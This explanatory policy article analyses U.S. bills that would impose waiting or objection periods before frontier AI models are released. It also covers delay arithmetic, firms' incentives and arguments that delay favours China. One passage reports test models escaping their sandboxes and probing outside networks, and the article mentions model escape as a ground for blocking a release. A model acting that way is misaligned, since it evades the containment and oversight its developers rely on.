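# Innovation and race arguments against waiting periods before the release of frontier AI models

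## What an objection window is and which proposals contain one

An objection window is a fixed period after a developer notifies a regulator of a new product, during which the regulator can object and the developer may not release the product. Since 2024, members of the United States Congress have proposed several such bills for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models, but Congress has enacted none of them. Supporters want officials to check for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, before outsiders can use the model. Opponents argue that any wait would help Chinese competitors, burden developers who publish their models openly and delay useful products.

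The strength of those objections depends on details that are rarely debated. Two bills can both require government testing before release, but one makes the developer wait three months for a possible veto while the other sets no waiting time.

The bills concern *frontier models*, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A statute needs a more precise definition, and drafters have tried basing one on either the amount of computation used in training or the danger a model poses. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, Senate bill S. 5616, covers models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The bill text that the Office of Senator Warner (2026) published in July 2026 instead covers any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, economic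 security or public health or safety. A developer can check the number of operations in its own computing records, but under a definition based on danger, it may not know whether the law applies until someone has tested the model.

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights. Anyone can then run or modify the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A competitor needs access to the stronger model to collect those outputs, so the release date matters to competitors as well as customers.

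### The parts of a window

In most proposals, releasing a model triggers the duty to notify, so release has to be defined. S. 5616 defines it as any step that makes the model available outside the developer's custody, whether by selling it, offering it as a service or publishing the weights. A company could therefore use a new model internally for as long as it liked without triggering the duty. A bill can also apply the duty to later versions of a model. Companies that update their models every few weeks might then have to give notice and wait each time.

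The developer then gives the government test results, access to the running model, or the weights themselves. An official who receives only the company's own results can check whether the company ran the tests properly and whether the scores look acceptable, but will probably miss any danger the tests did not cover. Access to the model lets the government run its own tests, but it needs people who know how to run them.

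The starting point of an objection window can matter as much as its length. The developer controls the start date if the window opens when it files its notice. But if the window opens only when the regulator *accepts* the notice as complete, the regulator can hold back acceptance while it asks for more documents, and a 90-day window may end much more than 90 days after filing. Extensions can also prolong the wait. If the regulator can extend the window only once, by a fixed length, the developer still has a latest possible end date, but there is no such date if the regulator can extend it as often as it likes.

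The simplest form of objection is an order forbidding release on grounds listed in the statute. A regulator might instead make release conditional on certain fixes, or might have to persuade a court to block it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill that takes the last approach. As the law firm Baker Botts describes it in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to point to a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A law could grant this kind of power without imposing a waiting period.

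Last, the law has to specify what happens if the period ends and the regulator has not acted, perhaps because it found no problem or because it lacked the staff to finish its review. Under a rule of *default release*, the developer may release the model. Under a *licence*, release is unlawful until the regulator gives permission, however long that takes. The two rules can look the same when the regulator is prompt. When it is slow, a licence delays the developer's release, while default release exposes the public to a model the regulator has not examined.

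Two milder arrangements often appear in the same news stories. In the first, a developer publishes a safety report or plan and releases the model when it chooses. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, is mostly of this kind. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would require companies training frontier models to disclose information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents to the authorities and let independent bodies check their work. The second is voluntary pre-release access, in which a developer lets government testers use a model early. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up such access for up to 30 days. A developer can legally decline, and one that takes part can still release the model despite the testers' misgivings.

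### Four federal proposals

The American AI Security Act comes closest to the full pattern. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, the Commerce Department would write the regulations, and developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their models before first releasing them and again before deploying substantially modified versions. Developers would also have to give the NSA information about each model's training, safety tests and deployment plans.

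The NSA would spend 30 days evaluating a model for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The evaluation can be extended by another 30 days. When Gottheimer announced the bill in September, the New Jersey 101.5 radio article *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* described this as a single extension, which would make the maximum 60 days.

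Under this bill, the NSA would object by issuing recommendations, which the developer would generally have to carry out before deploying the model. Adding a filter might take a few days, but a recommendation to remove a dangerous ability altogether could mean months of retraining and would work much like a ban. If the government doesn't finish its review within the time limit, the developer may deploy, so on MeriTalk's account the bill is a true objection window with default release. The Commerce Department would still have to settle some major questions by regulation. The most important may be what counts as a "substantial" modification, for reasons explained in the arithmetic below.

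S. 5616 is harder to classify than its reputation as a 90-day review bill suggests. Senator Mitt Romney of Utah introduced it in December 2024 with four colleagues from both parties, and AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, headed by an Under Secretary. Section 8(d) would have required anyone seeking to deploy a covered model to first run an evaluation designed by the office, then notify the Under Secretary in writing and submit the findings. The sponsors' summary, which the Office of Senator Angus King (2024) published with *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"*, calls this a take-home test. The office would have marked the results against a standard rubric and could have asked for more material.

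Under section 5(d), the Under Secretary may, but need not, open a review on receiving the notice, and must complete any review within 90 days of accepting the notice. The bill does not define acceptance. The Under Secretary then has up to five more days to tell the developer the result. The power to object is in section 5(e), which lets the Under Secretary prohibit deployment on finding that the model poses chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security that the developer has not sufficiently mitigated. The developer must receive an explanation, and can ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each with a 90-day limit. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model carries up to ten years in prison.

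The bill does not require a developer to wait while a review is under way. Section 9(a) only bars people from deploying a model that the Under Secretary *has already prohibited*. Read literally, the bill would let a developer run the evaluation, submit the findings on Monday and release the model on Tuesday. The developer would risk a prohibition weeks later. A company that runs its model on its own servers could then withdraw it, but a developer that had published the weights could not. Section 8(e) lets the Secretary of Commerce set timelines for the notice requirements by regulation, and a rule requiring notice 90 days before deployment would probably close this gap.

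The sponsors plainly intended a window. In their summary, they promise the Under Secretary "a 90-day window" and a "presumption of approval", and they liken the process to that of CFIUS, the federal committee that screens foreign investment in American companies for security risks. The presumption fits the structure of the bill, since a developer needs no approval and only a prohibition can stop it. But the text does not specify what happens if the office misses its 90-day deadline and objects on day 120. S. 5616 is best read as giving an official a power to object and a deadline for acting. It would have created a true objection window only if the Commerce Department had used its rule-making power to impose the wait.

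The Secure A.I. Development Act of July 2026 (S. 5061), from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, sets a waiting period but, according to summaries published by law and policy firms, includes no way for the NSA to object to a release. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* describes a duty to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before it enters interstate or foreign commerce. PolicyRisk's summary of the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) adds that developers would hand over the weights and details of how the model runs. Those that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. Because the penalty is for withholding the model from the NSA, a developer that had handed everything over could release it on day 21 even if the NSA had concerns.

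In September Warner proposed a second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*). Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main provisions. An AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security.

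Roll Call does not mention any power for the board to stop a release. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who blocked the bill, complained that it would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". This might suggest that he saw a veto in the bill, but his complaint would make just as much sense if he had only the enforceable standards in mind. Those standards could come close to a veto in practice. If the board tells a developer on day 20 that its model breaches a binding security control, a release on day 45 would presumably break the law, even if the board had never issued an order against the model. But enforcing general standards is different from objecting to a particular model because of what it can do. As reported, the bill sets a compulsory wait that includes an inspection, and there is not enough evidence to call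 it an objection window.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, is the last of the four proposals, and its rule sounds the most severe. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in September 2025. Section 4 forbids anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without taking part in a new evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Violators face a fine of at least $1 million a day. On request, developers must give the department their code, training data, weights and design details. The programme would test systems, using classified tests among other methods, and send each participant a formal report on the risks it found.

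The bill sets deadlines for the department (90 days to set up the programme and 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight) but none for reviewing a model. It also includes no step at which an official approves a model or objects to it. A developer that has joined the programme and answered every request has met the condition for deployment, even if the department's report is alarming. The programme's stated purpose is to gather evidence for Congress, and the bill mentions licensing only as one of the subjects that the department's later plan must cover.

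The text of S. 2938 neither requires nor clearly rules out reading "participate" to mean that a developer must complete the whole course of testing before release. If the department adopted that reading, the lack of a time limit would hurt developers rather than help them, because the tests could last as long as the department wished. The bill would then work much more like a licence than an objection window.

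Of the four proposals, only the Gottheimer-Lawler bill contains an objection window as written. S. 5616 includes a power to object but leaves the waiting period to regulation, Warner's September bill has a waiting period but no reported power to object, and Hawley's bill doesn't explicitly include either. The difference matters because some arguments against waiting periods are about the delay and others are about the power to object. The argument about losing ground to China is about delay, so it applies to Warner's 45 days whether or not the board can object. The fear that officials will suppress a useful model is about the power to object, and would apply to S. 5616 even if the review took only a few hours.

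### Counting the days

Suppose a developer has a model ready on 1 March, sends its notice that day and hands over everything the law requires. Under the American AI Security Act's 30-day period, the earliest release date is 31 March, or 30 April with an extension. The 45-day period in Warner's proposal ends on 15 April. If the office accepted the notice at once and regulations required the developer to wait, the 90-day period under S. 5616 would end on 30 May. A careful developer would wait until 4 June, in case the result came at the end of the five extra days. If the result that day were negative and the developer immediately requested a second review, the next 90 days would end on 2 September. No release date can be calculated under S. 2938.

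These dates overstate the delay that the law causes, because few developers would have released the model on 1 March anyway. They run safety tests of their own, fix what the tests turn up and prepare the servers. Where that work can go on while the regulator looks at the model, the two periods overlap and only the excess counts. Write *W* for the length of the window in days and *T* for the time that the developer would have spent on its own testing after the date of notice. Then

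added delay = max(0, *W* − *T*).

The "max" keeps the result from falling below zero, because a 30-day window neither delays nor speeds up a release when the developer needs 50 more days for its own purposes. The table assumes that the same model has 40 days of company testing left on 1 March, so the developer would have released it on 10 April without a window.

| Clock | Where it comes from | Earliest release with no testing left | Earliest release with 40 days of testing left | Added delay with 40 days of testing left |
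|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | Warner's July bill | 22 March | 10 April | 0 days |
| 30 days | American AI Security Act | 31 March | 10 April | 0 days |
| 45 days | Warner's September bill | 15 April | 15 April | 5 days |
| 60 days | American AI Security Act, extended | 30 April | 30 April | 20 days |
| 90 days | S. 5616, if regulations imposed the wait | 30 May | 30 May | 50 days |

Doubling the window from 30 days to 60 raises the added delay from nothing to 20 days, and doubling it from 45 to 90 multiplies the delay by ten. Arguments about "a waiting period" in general are therefore hard to assess. The same objection can have no force against one window and be serious against another, depending on *T*, which no bill mentions and which varies by company and model.

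The overlap between testing and the window also depends on how early a developer can give notice. If a company plans 60 days of testing from 1 March and can notify the regulator on the first day, a 90-day window delays release by 30 days. But S. 5616 requires the findings of the official evaluation to accompany the notice. If that evaluation takes up the first 20 days of testing, the window cannot start until 21 March, when 40 days of testing remain, and the delay rises to 50 days. A rule that lets developers file early and send results as they come in would delay releases less without shortening the regulator's review.

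A late or repeated start to the clock has a similar effect. Let *s* be the number of days between the developer's first notice and the day the clock starts for the last time. The added delay becomes max(0, *s* + *W* − *T*), with *T* still measured from the first notice. Under S. 5616, if the office took ten days to accept the notice, *s* would be 10 and the added delay would rise from the 50 days in the table to 60.

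Changes to the model could matter more. The developer will want to repair the faults that testing finds. If a repair on day 25 counted as a substantial modification that needed a fresh 30-day review, *s* would be 25, and the developer with 40 days of testing would lose 15 days where the table shows none. A repair on day 35 would bring the whole wait to 65 days, longer than the American AI Security Act allows for a single review with its extension. A regulator could avoid this by allowing safety repairs without a new notice, but it would then have to decide which changes are really repairs.

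## The case for a wait, and the case for blocking powers without one

Supporters of an objection window want officials to see what a powerful model can do while its developer still has sole control of it. After release, anyone with an account can look for its dangerous abilities, and competitors can start collecting its outputs to train their own models. The developer can still switch the model off if it hasn't published the weights, but by then someone may already have a working cyberattack or instructions for making a pathogen.

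Representative Gottheimer made this case at an event in Washington on 17 November 2026, a week after he introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk, he said it was very important to be "actually looking at these models before they're deployed" and argued that voluntary testing was no substitute for national security oversight.

Some dangers appear before release, though. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that recent safety lapses include test models escaping their sandboxes (the sealed-off systems where developers try them out) and probing outside networks. A wait before release does nothing about a model that gets out during testing. It helps most against misuse, which requires an outsider with bad intentions and access to the model.

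### What government testers would add

Gottheimer also wants the testers to work for the government. He said outside organisations can help developers assess their models but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

The clearances matter because testers need secret information to judge some answers. Suppose a model describes how to make a nerve agent. The description is dangerous only if it gets the difficult steps right, and governments keep some of those steps secret. A tester without a clearance may be unable to tell whether a plausible answer would work. Officials can't simply give their questions to a private auditor either, because the questions could reveal what the government considers difficult. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 seems to rest on similar reasoning. It directed the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified process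 for measuring what frontier models can do, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

Anthropic, which Gottheimer's bill would regulate, offers some support for his point about capacity. In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) admits that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist, and says that a government agency should ideally be able to carry out the evaluations.

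But officials can test models without making anyone wait. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 that give it early access to their models. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had reached similar agreements by the end of that month. So supporters of a compulsory window also have to explain why voluntary access isn't enough. They answer that a company can refuse it, and would have most reason to refuse when it was in a hurry or feared what the testers would find. Trump's order gives agencies no power to compel access. This is a prediction about incentives, and the agreements with five large developers are some evidence against it, although letting testers in burdens a company much less than holding a model back.

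Some supporters of compulsory checks want someone other than the NSA to carry them out. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee from January 2027, has called for independent audits before release, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado named third-party evaluation as a priority in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. A compulsory audit also makes the developer wait until the auditor finishes, which could take longer than the NSA's 30 days if there is no deadline.

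This is why supporters can present a short review deadline, with release allowed by default once it passes, as the moderate choice. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill caps a single review at 60 days, so the NSA can't hold up the industry merely by being slow. The sponsors thereby concede that delay has drawbacks, since otherwise they would have no reason to allow the release of an unexamined model on day 61.

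### Why competing firms might want the same rule

A company that would like to test its model for longer has to consider that competitors may release theirs first. Supporters of a waiting period argue that a rule binding every company could give each one the extra testing time it wants but can't get alone.

The numbers in this example are invented. Firms A and B have equally good models, and each would earn 50 if they released at the same time. Sixty more days of testing would cost a firm 5. Skipping those tests would cost it 15 on average, through lawsuits, recalls and lost trust. If one firm releases while the other is still testing, it takes 20 of the other's earnings.

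| Invented payoffs | B tests longer | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests longer** | A earns 45, B earns 45 | A earns 25, B earns 55 |
| **A releases early** | A earns 55, B earns 25 | A earns 35, B earns 35 |

If A expects B to test for longer, A earns 55 by releasing early and 45 by testing. If A expects B to release early, A earns 35 by doing the same and 25 by testing. Either way, A does better by releasing early. B faces the same choice, so both release early and earn 35, though each would earn 45 if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms might support a law that made them wait, even though neither would wait alone. A fine could have the same effect if each firm expected it to cost more than the 10 it gains by releasing early.

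More generally, let *g* be what a firm gains by going first, *r* the expected loss from skipping the tests, and *d* the cost of the extra testing. A rule that binds both firms makes each better off by *r* − *d*, and they need the rule only if going first is worth more than that. The argument therefore works when

0 < *r* − *d* < *g*.

If *r* − *d* is larger than *g*, the firms will test on their own. If *r* is smaller than *d*, a wait makes both firms poorer. The public might still benefit, because *r* includes only the firm's own losses and an epidemic would mostly hurt other people. This is the usual argument for regulating a hazard, but supporters who rely on it can't also claim that the firms should welcome the rule.

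In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump was suspicious and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. One possible explanation is something like the prisoner's dilemma, in which competitors can want a rule for everyone that none of them would adopt alone. Anthropic's safety policy fits this pattern. Since February 2026, the company has committed to pausing training only if it is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is material, according to Terms.Law's *Trump AI Policy Analysis 2026* (2026).

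None of this shows that the companies want an objection window. Amodei was asking for slower development, but a window delays only release, so a developer could spend the wait training its next model. Self-interest could also explain such requests. When Amodei proposed in June that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

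Whether the firms need a law or only a promise from each other depends on the payoffs. Suppose a firm gains only 8 by going first, because some of the customers its rival loses delay buying instead of switching. Releasing early while the other firm tests would then bring in 43, less than the 45 each firm gets if both test. So each firm will test as long as it trusts the other to do so, and a public pledge with some way of checking it might be enough. With the original numbers, a pledge would fail because each firm would gain 10 by breaking it.

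Competitors that agree to delay their products may also violate antitrust law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt in Congress to create an exemption for AI. An exemption that covered agreements to delay would make them lawful but wouldn't require companies to keep them.

The whole argument is weakest when a serious rival lies outside the rule. Suppose the law binds A, while B is in another country and can release when it likes. A has to test and earns 25, while B releases early and earns 55. Each would have earned 35 without the law, so it leaves A 10 worse off and B 20 better off, and the public still gets B's untested model. An American law would leave Chinese developers in roughly B's position, at least for models they release at home or publish as weights. It could also exempt some American developers. Anthropic's framework,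 for instance, would exempt a company with annual AI revenue below $500 million and an AI research budget below $1 billion, even if it had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations.

How much this matters depends on how close the outsider is. If B is six months away from a comparable model, it has nothing to release during A's 60 days, so no customers switch and A's only expense is its testing. If B were A's only competitor, A would have no reason to rush and no need for a law. But if A also has a close rival at home, the law solves the problem between those two and gives B little advantage. The collective-action argument is therefore strongest when the rule covers all the closest competitors and the outsiders are well behind.

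A waiting period can affect firms differently even when it covers all of them. If firm A would have tested its model for 60 days anyway and firm B for ten, a 60-day wait delays only B, by 50 days. A then has a commercial reason to support the law, unrelated to safety. The law also has to lead to some testing, since a firm that sits idle for 60 days delays its release and learns nothing about its model.

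### Blocking a release without a standing wait

Anthropic wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous model but does not want every model to wait. Its June framework says there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" deployments that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, and offers legislators a range of options.

Under one of these, an agency could act only after finding one of four violations. Three are procedural: the developer did not publish the required reports and evaluations, the outside evaluator was not independent or qualified, or the evaluator did not get enough time or access. The fourth is that the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models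 already in use.

Anthropic suggests several ways to stop an agency from abusing this power. For example, the agency might have to sue for each remedy, or it might be barred from acting on its own assessment of risk. The second restriction would conflict with Gottheimer's argument about classified knowledge. If the NSA found a danger that the company and its evaluator had both missed, the agency could not act on the finding.

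Anthropic confirmed in October 2026 that it was circulating a draft bill among legislators, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* To block a model under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed an imminent danger above the thresholds of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or badly hurt. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The draft omits the June framework's fourth category, automated research that could make the other three worse. It also omits chemical and radiological weapons, which the NSA would look for under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill.

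Under the draft, the department would get much of its information from outside evaluators. According to Baker Botts, they would register with the department, periodically review developers and their models, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. A developer could pay its evaluator directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, but that rule would not stop it from picking the most lenient registered evaluator. Anthropic's framework acknowledges this problem and suggests that the government could assign highly rated evaluators at random, but neither Baker Botts nor Business Today mentions such a provision in the draft.

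No other federal agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. Export controls imposed by another agency had recently forced Anthropic to withdraw two models between 12 June and 1 July. The company's spokesperson said only that the draft was in line with the June framework, so any link between the withdrawals and the draft is speculation.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the House's FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. One difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Gold's *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026)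 reports that Anthropic was on the defensive within days of the draft's appearance.

Three senators had already spent months on a bill with its own blocking power: Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 11 September, Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* described a proposed "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators also aimed to let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe, though companies could challenge such a decision in federal court. A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and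 send government auditors to test its products.

Who has to go to court matters a great deal. If the government can order a halt and the company has to sue to lift it, the model may stay off the market while the judge considers the case, and the delay hurts the company. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to sue first, so the model can stay available until the judge rules, and the public bears the risk of any delay. The Senate negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which relayed a report by Punchbowl News, they were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The company objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to obtain injunctions, and wanted developers to be required to tell the public about the risks of their systems.

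The senators also disagreed about testing. Thune said that his bill let companies opt into tests before deployment, while Democrats wanted to require them, according to Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*. Cantwell also wanted to give the Commerce Department the power to make rules, which Thune feared would give the executive too much control. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that she had posted her concerns on X earlier in the month. Thune maintained that Congress could set guardrails without harming America's position in the AI race. That is easier to claim for a bill with optional tests, but a power to block unsafe models is of little use if their developers can decline the tests that would show they are unsafe.

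Cruz had already cancelled one markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, before the August recess. He said he wanted to concentrate on child safety, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September, and that both Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated, but in November he still hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

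### Whether the government would learn in time

Supporters of a waiting period object that a regulator without advance notice may learn of a danger too late. Anthropic's framework requires a developer to publish a system card, which reports a model's test results and abilities, *when* it deploys the model for general access. In an example with invented intervals, a developer releases a model and its system card on 1 March. An evaluator needs ten days to find a serious danger and uses the full 72 hours to report it. The Commerce Department takes a week to prepare its case, and the judge rules five days later. By then it is 26 March, and the public has had the model for 25 days. A real case could move faster, but under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill the NSA would have had 30 days with the model before anyone else outside the developer could use it.

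Anthropic can answer that governments already often see models before release. It says it submits its own systems to CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment. Its framework would also give evaluators access to a developer's most capable models, and the six-monthly risk reports would have to cover any internal model that was substantially riskier than those on the market. An evaluator might therefore warn of a danger before a release. For imminent dangers, the framework suggests fast-tracked lawsuits, or temporary orders that lapse unless a court upholds them. Anthropic thereby concedes that a court working at its normal pace could let a dangerous model circulate for too long. Gottheimer and Lawler make a similar concession by setting a deadline for reviews, which could otherwise delay a safe model for too long.

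This answers only part of the objection. Early access for CAISI is the same voluntary arrangement that supporters of a window don't trust. The evaluators' access would be compulsory, but a developer could finish a model and release it between two risk reports. A faster court would shorten only the last stage, saving five of the 25 days in the example if it ruled the same day. A temporary order might also save some of the department's week, but the evaluator would still need ten days to find the danger.

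A law could also require notice when a developer finishes training a model or begins its own safety tests, without forbidding release at any time after that. The regulator would then have the developer's whole testing period, *T* in the earlier formula, and the law would not delay any release. But a developer that tests for only five days would give the regulator only five days, and supporters worry most about hasty developers. The law could fix this only by guaranteeing the regulator a minimum period, and a developer that finished its tests sooner would have to wait.

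## The argument that delay hands the advantage to China

An American law can't make Chinese developers wait, and opponents argue that Chinese companies would use an American delay to catch up or pull ahead. Senators, investors and executives made versions of this argument well before the 2026 bills.

### The argument in its holders' words

Senator Cruz was making this argument by mid-2024, when he was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. In prepared remarks included in the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he said overly broad regulation would protect large incumbents "while driving real innovation across the Pacific to China". He added that Beijing was happy to let Congress handicap the American industry.

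At a hearing in May 2025, Cruz, by then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked whether America would choose entrepreneurial freedom or "the command and control policies of Europe" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). He said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, and that the American one was now more than 50% larger, thanks to technology and shale. But shale has nothing to do with software rules, and such a broad comparison can't show what harm a wait of a few weeks would do. Four months later he said that if China won, the world would risk "an order built on surveillance and coercion" (Senate Commerce Committee, *AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*). He nevertheless negotiated in 2026 over a bill that would let the government block unsafe models.

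At the May 2025 hearing, Cruz asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, how harmful it would be to winning the race if America followed the European Union and created a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman's reply, "I think that would be disastrous", has been much quoted. He then talked about computing infrastructure, algorithms and data, and warned that people would use a better product from elsewhere if rules held American companies back. He did not discuss a wait of any particular length. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said more directly that preapproval requirements "would really slow innovation in the country".

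Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, replied that he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style preapproval. He had a point, since S. 5616 had lapsed with the previous Congress and Hawley's bill was four months away. Altman was condemning a heavy-handed approval process that nobody in the room had defended, so his answer doesn't automatically apply to a 30-day window with default release. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, though he feared policy could easily go too far.

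OpenAI's position has changed more than once. In 2023 Altman endorsed independent licensing for certain models, as Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) noted after the hearing. In June 2026 OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a stronger CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, described the centrepiece as a compulsory CAISI evaluation before release. Much like Warner's September bill, the proposal would create a waiting period without a power to object. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline.

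OpenAI then called for mandatory national safety rules in September. Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that strong safeguards "are not a concession against innovation" and that people would not adopt American AI unless they trusted it. He did not mention a waiting period and still warned against rules that drive innovation overseas. OpenAI used American leadership to argue against prior approval in 2025 and now uses it to argue for regulation.

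The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made an investor's version of this argument in its advice on the federal AI Action Plan. It wrote that startups must be able to compete with richer companies, or America risked "surrendering" its leadership to other countries, "particularly China". According to a16z's introduction to its "Little Tech Agenda", the firm's policy staff want the law to regulate harmful use of AI but not the development of models. An objection window doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it restricts the developer rather than the person who misuses the model, but lets the developer continue training.

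In June 2026 David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's "AI czar" and still advises him, said that an "FDA for AI", modelled on the federal drug regulator, could lose America the race to China. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. "So really, every month counts." He was already arguing for light regulation in 2025, when he put the lead at three to six months, according to PC Gamer.

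In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in blind tests of front-end coding. Sacks complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly through the push for federal agencies to approve models before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. But no American law imposed a waiting period when Moonshot built Kimi K3, so the model is evidence that America's lead narrowed without one, at least in some kinds of coding.

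Sacks doesn't object to every review. Trump's order of June 2026 gave the government 30 days with a model, down from 90 in an earlier version. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quotes him calling the change "a game changer" because companies could take part "without delaying new model releases". In the terms of the earlier formula, he objected to the added delay. A compulsory 30-day window that overlapped with a company's own testing might add no more delay than the voluntary one, though he could still object to the compulsion.

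Trump cancelled the signing of the earlier order over similar worries, and in September he answered calls for a slowdown by saying that America was ahead of China and "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026).

### Three losses and what each would require

"Losing to China" can mean having worse models, fewer customers and less say over technical standards abroad, or weaker armed forces and intelligence agencies. A release delay would cause each of these losses only under certain conditions.

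| Loss | What has to be true | What the delay has to slow |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Holding back one model slows work on the next. Chinese developers keep their pace meanwhile. American developers can't make up the time. | Training |
| Customers and standards | A good enough Chinese alternative is available during the wait. Customers who choose it stay with it. They care more about getting a model early than about who has checked it. | Release |
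| Military or intelligence advantage | Agencies can't use the model until the public can, or the wait slows later models. A gap of that length affects what they can do. | Access by agencies, or training |

**Capability.** A developer can keep training its next model during the wait, and under S. 5616 it could use the finished model to help. Suppose a company plans to release models on 1 March and 1 July, and each waiting period delays release by 20 days. If training continues, the models come out on 21 March and 21 July, each 20 days late. The delays would accumulate only if the company stopped work on the second model until it could release the first, in which case the second would come out on 10 August.

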